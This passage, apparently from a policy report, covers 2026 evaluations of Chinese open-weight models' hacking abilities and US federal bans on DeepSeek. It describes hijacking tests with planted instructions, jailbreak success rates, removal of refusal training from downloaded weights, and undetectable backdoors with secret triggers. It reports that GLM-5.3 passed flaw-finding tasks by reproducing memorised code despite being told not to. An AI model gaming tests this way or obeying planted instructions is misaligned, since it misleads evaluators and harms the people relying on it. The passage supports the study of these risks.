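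Models separated by a short lag can still differ enormously in what they can do. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles that CAISI used, puts models into unfamiliar interactive games. In October 2026, ARC Prize scored DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 5.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% on 9 July, so measured back to that date, DeepSeek was a little over three months behind. But GPT-6 scored 99.95% on 2 September, eight weeks after GPT-5.6. For anyone whose work resembles that test, the DeepSeek and GPT-6 scores are far more useful than the lag in months.

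## Cyber tests in 2026: from models judged weak to models judged dangerous

In September 2025, CAISI told buyers that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones and were easier to hijack. In June 2026, a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' warnings that Chinese open-weight models had become good enough at hacking for criminals to want them.

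A weak or easily hijacked model harms the organisation that uses it, and that organisation can choose another, whereas a model that helps attackers harms people who may never have heard of it. A device ban is therefore a sensible response to weak models but almost useless against dangerous ones, because a ransomware gang can still download GLM after a ministry forbids its staff to use it.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

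CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and CAISI (2026) released it on 17 July, a month after the model came out. As with DeepSeek, CAISI's staff ran downloaded weights on their own servers. They called GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber capability. It therefore trailed those models by about six months overall but only four months in cyber, which had been one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest fields.

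The table gives CAISI's scores, in per cent, on the two cyber benchmarks and two others.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

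Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of milestones it reaches, from causing a crash up to running code of the attacker's choosing. A model can therefore score 21% without completing any attack.

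Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language.

CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models for these capability tests so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public can't buy those versions. The scores measure what the models can do, which may be much more than a hacker with an ordinary subscription could get them to do.

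### Hijacking and refusals

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's 2025 models had. CAISI used HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works through invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain an attacker's instructions. For each model, the testers used practice runs to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then tested that attack on new scenarios. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

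Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 on those attacks, but CAISI also tested each model with an automated system that devised new ones. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models. This second test covered only one attacker task, so CAISI was right to say only that GLM-5.2 is "potentially" more robust than other Chinese models. Even so, its results are a reason not to apply the "12 times" figure from September 2025 to Chinese models in general.

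The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

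Refusing requests only when they sound malicious does little to stop attackers who don't state their intent. But security researchers routinely build exploits for known flaws, so a model that always refused to build them would be of little use to defenders.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before CAISI published on GLM-5.2. A week later, the British and American institutes issued *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and because of how the model was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their tests. They estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone.

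| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in code execution | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in a simulated network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models behind the 76% average. Those models are probably newer than Mythos Preview, which scored 57% in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between the two documents, so a difference of a few points on this benchmark means little.

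Code execution, the most serious result on ExploitBench, means the attacker can run their own program on the target. Kimi K3 earned all of its 32% from lesser milestones. The scores of 76% and 32% therefore greatly understate the difference for someone who needs a complete attack on a modern browser, because the higher-scoring side achieved code execution about half the time and Kimi K3 never did.

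Kimi K3's result was more worrying on the network test, "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed the exercise, and the best two did so in six and seven out of ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if directed to and given initial access. The simulation used to test it is easier than most real networks because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately built in for the attacker to find. The model also made only ten attempts, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

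Shen presented the assessment as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models, but someone who read only about the completed run could just as easily have used it to increase that anxiety.

### UK AISI's estimate of the gap

Also in July, UK AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025.

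The lower end comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, with difficulty ranging from technical novice to expert. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The upper end comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

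On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. DeepSeek's lag on that test must therefore be more than seven months, so the "four to seven" month range mainly describes GLM-5.2. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used fewer networks.

At the developers' listed prices, a full-length run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was by far the cheapest, but it also made much less progress.

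UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Open models began to repeat those jumps within weeks.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Z.ai was now giving the same warning about its own product that outsiders had given in June.

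ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. Three weeks earlier, the best Chinese result had been Kimi K3's 32%, though the comparison is rough because Zhipu (Z.ai) ran its own test. Japan's AI Safety Institute also evaluated the model's ability to develop attack code and published its results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's performance.

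Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The base model is the same as GLM-5.2's. The card calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected, but Axios reports that Z.ai also deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks.

CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In their view, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, the kind of ability that had led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview in April.

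Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.2 and later GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 often made early progress but completed none of them, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three at least once each and refused nothing. This was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

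Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used the original code, which it had memorized in training. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models.

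The problem could affect CyberGym, a benchmark that tests how well models find known flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it, ahead of every American model in Z.ai's comparison. If memory helps there as well, the score is weaker evidence of an ability to find new flaws than it appears. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the cyber lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI reported in October was for GLM-5.3.

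### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the 81% score

On 23 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it says is K3 with much more post-training (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

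All three figures come from one comparison by Moonshot, so the rise from 33% to 81% appears to be real and measured on a single test. The 33% is close to the 32% that the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which suggests but doesn't prove that Moonshot used the same test. If it did, an open-weight model passed the American average of 76% within three months, by its developer's own measurement.

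In either case, "cut its hacking skills" is true only in comparison with a version that Moonshot never released. The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but the released model still scored 48 points higher than the one it replaced, so the public got a far more capable hacking tool despite the safeguard.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old one. Kimi performed about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

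*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the networks had real-time antivirus software on every machine and that a successful run with Kimi cost about $42. UK AISI had disabled Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison, while Kimi ran as Moonshot had released it and did not refuse any requests.

In July, the two institutes had found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the frontier and unable to achieve code execution on any ExploitBench task. This was accurate for K3, but it was out of date as a guide to what downloadable models could do by the end of August, when Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was already out of date when CAISI published it, because Moonshot had announced a stronger model the day before.

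### Behind the frontier and still dangerous

A lag in months measures a model's relative capability, which is how it compares with the best model available at the time. It doesn't measure absolute capability, which is what the model can do to a given target and is what matters to a ransomware victim.

Kimi K3's single complete run of "The Last Ones" illustrates the difference. Suppose its true success rate is 10% and the best closed model's is 70%. The closed model would be seven times as reliable, but an attacker who made ten independent attempts with Kimi would still have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). At the prices UK AISI found for GLM-5.2, ten full-length runs would cost less than $500. The lack of alarms in the simulation matters so much because failed attempts on a real network might alert the defenders.

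The danger can also grow while the lag between closed and open models stays constant. If closed models reach the skill level needed for a certain kind of attack, and open models reach it four months later, the lag delays public access to that capability but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months later. UK AISI wrote in December that the gap had "broadly held" but that open models had become more capable.

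UK AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws. But four to seven months is too short for many organisations to replace old systems.

In the newsletter essay *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that access to a model matters as well as its skill. Most of the criminal economy, he writes, isn't held back by any one difficult task, but private AI agents could help it with many ordinary ones. A criminal can run GLM-5.2 on a private machine without a company watching, whereas Anthropic can monitor the users of its stronger models and close their accounts. Saxe's argument is persuasive about the volume of tasks agents could help with, but GLM-5.2 failed to complete any of Irregular's 13 scenarios, which suggests that in June criminals would still have had to do much of the work themselves.

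### Why safeguards on downloaded weights can be removed

A developer can protect a model by training it to refuse requests, which changes the weights, or by adding separate software that screens requests and monitors what the model does. Z.ai did both for GLM-5.3, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen.

Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to run the surrounding software. The refusal training comes with the download, but the user can alter the weights to remove it. CAISI calls its results on GLM-5.2 a lower bound for this reason. It measured how easily people could misuse the model by rewording requests and did not test a copy with the refusals removed, so even a perfect score would apply only to the unmodified model.

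Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a rival's, so independent testers should repeat the experiment. As with DeepSeek's models, though, the exact rate matters mostly for casual users and people using a hosted copy.

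Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. If a closed model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can withdraw it or add a filter overnight. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai published them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The two-week delay gave Z.ai's partners a head start, but that protection ended with the release.

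Leaving dangerous material out of training, as Moonshot does, is harder to undo because the user has to teach the model something it never learned. It is probably the more promising method for open weights, but UK AISI's December results show that Moonshot hasn't yet left out enough.

### The defenders' case for open weights

UK AISI makes the point about permanence firmly, but it also lists benefits of open models. An organisation can keep its data private and adapt the model to its own work, and nobody can change or withdraw the model without the organisation's consent. Researchers can also study the weights directly, as some of the institute's staff do.

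Security teams can also argue that they need models that will do exploit work without requiring a reason, a trait CAISI recorded as a weakness. When Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports.

Z.ai makes the same case on a larger scale. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote when it launched GLM-5.3. "It must also have an open shield." It says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and it offers to scan open-source code for its maintainers. Small security teams seldom get early access to restricted American models. Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but they think its weak safeguards make attackers significantly more capable.

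Finding flaws doesn't require public weights, however. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The Hugging Face case is a better argument for openness, because an outside company's filter couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Better access schemes for defenders might solve that problem too, but a team responding to a breach can't wait for its application to be approved.

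The other difficulty is how quickly defenders can respond. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos replies that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. Epoch AI found some support for this in October. Defenders had already fixed flaws in the Firefox browser, but GLM-5.3 turned the published fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

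## US procurement law and guidance on Chinese AI

By late 2026 the most capable Chinese models in government cyber tests came from Z.ai and Moonshot, but the three main federal purchasing bans in force targeted DeepSeek. None of these bans depends on a test score. Congress wrote two of them into the defence act for fiscal 2026, and DHS imposed the third in a July 2026 order.

### Two bills that have not passed

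Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025. They worried that the Chinese government could use the app for surveillance and misinformation, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. LaHood cited CAISI's findings in support of the bill that autumn, but he had introduced it before they were published.

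The bill covers the DeepSeek app and any successor "application or service" from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and operations, would have 60 days to write standards for removing the software, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* lists exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers. The bill does not appear to cover a copy of DeepSeek's weights on an American company's servers. It was still in a House committee in July 2026, when DHS issued a much wider ban.

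The No Adversarial AI Act was introduced on 25 June 2025, three months before CAISI's first evaluation. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) describes it as a bill to prohibit agencies from using AI controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, the interagency body that assesses suppliers, would list AI that a foreign adversary "produced or developed" and update the list at least every 180 days.

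According to Congress Docket's section-by-section summary, *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*, an AI can be removed from the list only if its owner certifies that it does not come from a foreign adversary. The council then reviews the claim. Moonshot's Kimi would therefore stay on the list even if it got a perfect score on every CAISI test.

However, the bill may be weaker than its sponsors suggest. Its House sponsor, John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, said it would ban "all foreign adversary AI models" from federal systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). But the House Rules Committee (2025) posted a version, drafted as an amendment to the defence bill, that would require agencies at a minimum to "consider for exclusion and removal" AI provided by a listed entity. Read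 literally, that would let an agency consider Alibaba's Qwen, decide to keep it and still comply. The word "provided" also leaves it unclear whether the duty covers a Chinese model that an American company hosts. Agency heads could approve exceptions for research, among other purposes, after notifying OMB and Congress.

Moolenaar has justified the bill by pointing to China's conduct. In 2025, CDO Magazine quoted him as saying, "The CCP doesn't innovate it steals, scales, and subverts." In October 2026, still describing what the bill would do "if passed", he cited his committee's investigation of DeepSeek and did not mention CAISI.

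### The defence acts for fiscal 2026 and 2027

Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence bill that became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices within 30 days. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a copy of the text with commentary, gives the definition as any AI that DeepSeek or High-Flyer develops, any "successor" AI, and AI from any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. The ban would therefore cover an American start-up with enough High-Flyer money, regardless of what its model could do or how it was built.

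Contractors may not use covered AI to perform a defence contract, but the section does not bar them from using it in unrelated business. The text is less clear about models derived from covered AI. If an American company retrains DeepSeek V4 and sells the result under its own name, a contractor could argue that DeepSeek did not develop the new model, while the Pentagon could call it a successor.

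For other Chinese developers, the act required the Secretary of Defense, within the same 30 days, only to "consider" issuing guidance against their AI. The guidance would cover AI from companies that are based in the four adversary countries, are under their unmitigated control or appear on certain government lists, if the secretary determines that the AI poses a risk to national security. If the secretary issues the guidance, a matching ban on contractors takes effect.

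Under the text of the act, the Pentagon doesn't have to remove Kimi, GLM or Qwen unless the secretary decides that it should. Some professional summaries leave out this condition. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) that section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from using AI systems "domiciled in covered nations". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* also describes a ban on systems from those countries. Under that reading, the Pentagon would have had to remove all three models by January 2026.

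Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, accurately describes section 1532 and compares it with section 6604, which effectively bans the DeepSeek app on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. That ban is narrower because it covers only the app, while section 1532 covers all of DeepSeek's models. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* places these provisions in a series of defence-bill bans that includes the 2019 ban on Huawei's telecommunications equipment.

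The secretary can waive section 1532 case by case for scientific research, national security testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, or "mission critical functions". The Pentagon can therefore test DeepSeek's models, but the act has no procedure for lifting the ban if they perform well. Section 1532 doesn't mention CAISI, which had published its evaluation of DeepSeek more than two months before the act became law.

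Congress included testing requirements in other parts of the same act. Kraus notes that section 1533 requires the Pentagon to create an assessment framework, with testing procedures and security requirements, and apply it to all its major AI systems. Section 1513 orders security standards that will become conditions of the relevant contracts. The Pentagon is therefore supposed to judge most AI on its performance, but to judge DeepSeek's AI on the identity of its developer.

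The fiscal 2027 defense bill may change the rules again. AI measures were among the main China provisions in both chambers' proposals in August 2026, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). By mid-October, only the House had passed its version. Neither version binds agencies until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

### The DHS order and federal contractors

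The DHS order is the widest of the three bans. It covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so it almost certainly includes the American company's retrained V4. Agencies must also remove these products from their approved lists and online purchasing sites, according to Bot Mutiny. The order does not apply to national security systems or systems that handle the most sensitive intelligence.

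A standard clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30, bars contractors from supplying an excluded product or using one in performing the contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. SamSearch adds that contractors must check the government's contracting database for new orders. The Korea Times reports that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek outside federal contracts.

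An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product had 60 days from the order's "issuance" to request an exception. It had to give a compelling justification, such as the effect on its mission, and describe any other protections it would use. CISA decides whether to grant the exception. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. If they run from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, about four weeks before DHS disclosed the order (Nagle 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). If they run from publication on 20 October, agencies have until 19 December. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a company selling them a product built on DeepSeek may not have known about it until October.

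A test result could have influenced this ban before DHS issued it. The security council can accept referrals from inside or outside government and consider both public and secret information, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). None of the order's footnoted sources that Bot Mutiny lists is a CAISI evaluation, but the council may have considered one.

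The law behind the order applies to any supplier that officials consider a risk, not only Chinese ones. In its first use, the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence contracts starting in July 2025. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) describes that order as indefinite, though the law requires officials to review their orders at least once a year. After the Trump administration took action against the American developer Anthropic, Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?* examined the law as one of two that let the government exclude a supplier.

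### OMB, GSA and the states

OMB's guidance applies to AI purchases generally. In memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025), OMB tells agencies to favour AI developed and produced in the United States, but does not ban foreign AI. In M-26-04 (December 2025), it tells agencies to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality in contracts for large language models. These terms concern a model's behaviour and apply regardless of the developer's nationality. CAISI's count of answers that repeat Communist Party narratives would be relevant evidence of whether a model meets them.

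The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the government, has been drafting its own rule on buying large language models. The draft does not bind agencies or their suppliers. Contractors had until 3 August 2026 to comment, and they thought the draft had improved but still needed changes, according to *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026).

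The best-known state measures predate CAISI's first evaluation and are also based on origin. Virginia's February 2025 order covers contractors as well as employees. According to LexBlog, it bars contractors from using DeepSeek's AI on equipment the state owns or leases, and bars everyone from using it over the state's wireless networks.

A Kansas bill, HB 2313, covers DeepSeek and other AI platforms "controlled by a country of concern", according to its caption on LegiPlex's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* page. If an American cloud provider runs Kimi on its own machines, a state official would have to decide whether the bill applies because Moonshot made the model or doesn't because the provider controls the platform.

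### Whether a test result could lift a ban

| Rule and latest known status | Trigger | Contractors | US-hosted copies and derivatives | Exceptions or review | CAISI cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act: in committee, July 2026 | Named app | Bill addresses agency systems | Apparently outside the definition | Law enforcement, national security, security research | Not when introduced; by a sponsor later |
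| No Adversarial AI Act: not passed, October 2026 | List based on country | Bill addresses agency use | Unclear | Agency exceptions; owner can dispute origin | Not when introduced |
| Section 1532, DeepSeek ban: in force | Named companies and their stakes | Yes, on defence contracts | Copies yes, derivatives unclear | Case-by-case waivers | No |
| Section 1532, optional guidance: secretary had to consider it by January 2026 | Country, control or list, plus a risk finding | Yes, if the secretary issues it | Depends on the guidance | Case-by-case waivers | No |
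| DHS order: in force | Named company, after a risk assessment | Yes, through the contract clause | Yes | CISA exceptions; yearly review | Not among the reported sources |

Most of these rules depend on who made the model, and none sets an evaluation score that would end a ban. But the rules in force name a company, so they aren't a general ban on Chinese AI. The proposals that would cover every Chinese developer either haven't passed or are optional.

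Test results can still matter wherever an official has to judge risk. For example, a finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks could help persuade the Secretary of Defense to issue the optional guidance. A good result on hijacking could support a request to CISA for an exception. Officials can add a company to the rules because of a bad result, but a good result at most gives them a reason to make an exception.

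### The case for rules based on origin

A model can behave well in every test and still contain a backdoor. If it misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. The chance is close to zero if the trigger is a phrase that only the developer knows. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee make a version of this argument in their November 2026 report. They found that Chinese models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

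That is equally true of American models, so singling out Chinese ones requires a reason to think their developers are more likely to plant a backdoor. The reason usually given is the Chinese intelligence law that the Czech warning cited. CAISI reported no backdoor in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, but on this argument that is only mildly reassuring.

The legal argument is much stronger for a hosted service than for downloaded model weights. Chinese officials could order DeepSeek to hand over the prompts it receives without the customer ever knowing, but they can't alter weights that an agency has already downloaded. To compromise that copy, they would have had to act before DeepSeek released the model, and Chinese companies and ministries would then be using copies with the same flaw. That would be risky for Beijing, though a flaw that only a secret trigger activates could reduce the harm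 to Chinese users.

Origin-based rules are also easy to apply when a product carries the developer's name, which a purchasing officer can check in a minute. An agency that relied on tests would need new ones for every version and every retrained copy. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, was out of date on the day it appeared. The advantage of origin-based rules is smaller for derivatives, because someone has to trace a renamed model back to its source before applying the rule.

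The House committees also argue for acting early. They cite the $5 billion programme that Congress had to fund, years after the first warnings, to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. Replacing an AI model is usually much easier than replacing radios on cell towers, but the committees say it can take months if a company has built other products around the model.

### The case for rules based on tests

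A rule based on nationality still allows models that are just as unsafe as the ones it bans. In the Gray Swan hijacking contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than DeepSeek V3.1, but no procurement ban followed. A maximum hijacking rate for every supplier would better protect an agency worried about hijacked AI agents.

A rule that names a company also becomes outdated. Congress and DHS named DeepSeek, so their bans didn't cover GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which were better at cyberattacks than DeepSeek's models. Testing would identify whichever model is currently the problem, though an agency that avoids a model can still be attacked by someone using it.

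Tests also give developers a reason to improve, but DeepSeek would get no credit from DHS for matching GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It may not care about the small amount of federal business it has lost, but other buyers often copy federal rules.

The choice between the two approaches depends on which risk an agency is trying to avoid. Origin is the right test for a service hosted in China, because the danger is legal access to data, which no benchmark measures. For a copy with no internet access, the model's behaviour on the agency's own work is more informative than where its developer is based. Agencies with the most sensitive work could still reasonably refuse the copy, since they can't accept even a small chance of a backdoor. The Czech government made roughly this distinction by exempting local copies that can't contact DeepSeek, but DHS did not.

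### An example: summarising letters from the public

Suppose a civilian agency has 10,000 letters about a proposed regulation and wants a tool to summarise them. Many contain names and addresses, and some describe medical conditions. The agency could paste the letters into the DeepSeek app, use DeepSeek V4 Pro through an American cloud provider, or run the model on its own servers. The table shows which published findings are relevant to each choice.

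| Finding | DeepSeek app | US-hosted copy | Agency's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores user data in China | Decisive | Irrelevant if the host keeps prompts | Irrelevant if the copy is cut off |
| Security flaws in the phone apps | Relevant on phones | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| High hijacking rates in 2025 models | Partly relevant | Partly relevant | Partly relevant |
| High jailbreaking rates in 2025 models | Barely relevant | Barely relevant | Barely relevant |
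| Party narratives | Relevant to letters about China | Same | Same |
| V4's eight-month capability lag | Barely relevant | Barely relevant | Barely relevant |
| Kimi's and GLM's cyber skills | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The agency can rule out DeepSeek's app without a benchmark because the letters would go to China. If an American company hosts the model, the agency should ask who can read the prompts, how long the host keeps them and whether it ever forwards requests to DeepSeek. CAISI's evaluations don't cover any of this. If the agency runs the model on its own servers, it has to secure them itself.

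CAISI's hijacking tests used agents that could send email and run programs, but a summarising tool needs neither ability. If the tool has no network access or other software to control, a malicious letter can't make it send anyone's address to a stranger. The letter might still contain an instruction such as "report that this writer supports the regulation". CAISI's 2025 rates are for older models and different tasks, so they don't show how often V4 would follow such an instruction.

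The agency could run its own tests. Its staff could plant instructions in 300 sample letters and check whether the summaries followed them. If none did, staff could be 95% confident that the true success rate for that kind of attack was below about 1%. They could also check a few hundred summaries against the original letters for accuracy. They would learn more from this than from CAISI's eight-month estimate, because none of the nine benchmarks behind that estimate tests summarising.

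The model's cost would hardly matter. If each letter is 500 tokens and each summary 100, the tool reads five million tokens and writes one million. At the developers' prices in CAISI's 2026 comparison, this would cost $12.18 with V4 Pro and $8.25 with GPT-5.4 mini. Other hosts may charge different prices for V4, but staff time would almost certainly cost more than either model.

In December 2026, the DHS order rules out all three options. The app and the downloaded weights are DeepSeek products, and the American cloud service is a third-party product built on one. To use any of them, the agency would need an exception from CISA, and it would struggle to give a compelling reason for one when a cheaper American model can do the job. If it wants to keep the letters on its own machines, it can run an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss. The ban therefore barely limits the agency in this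 task, even though most of the reasons for it don't apply to an offline copy.

A Pentagon office would also be barred from all three options under section 1532, unless the secretary granted a waiver. Section 6604 would ban the app from an intelligence agency's national security systems, but it doesn't clearly cover a copy of the weights. A private company with no federal contract could choose any of the three.

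If the agency picks Moonshot's Kimi instead, none of the three bans would stop an official from pasting the letters into Kimi's own app and sending them to a Chinese company, because none of them names Moonshot. The agency's head or its privacy rules could still forbid this, and probably would. But the DHS order bans an offline copy of DeepSeek that sends nothing to China and does not ban Kimi's app, which a Chinese company runs.

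## Attempts to restrict Chinese models in the wider US market

The federal purchasing bans do not cover most of the American economy. A company with no government contracts can send prompts to DeepSeek, rent Kimi from a cloud provider or build a product on Qwen. Some Trump administration officials wanted to restrict such uses in 2025, but their colleagues stopped them.

### Four measures that officials dropped

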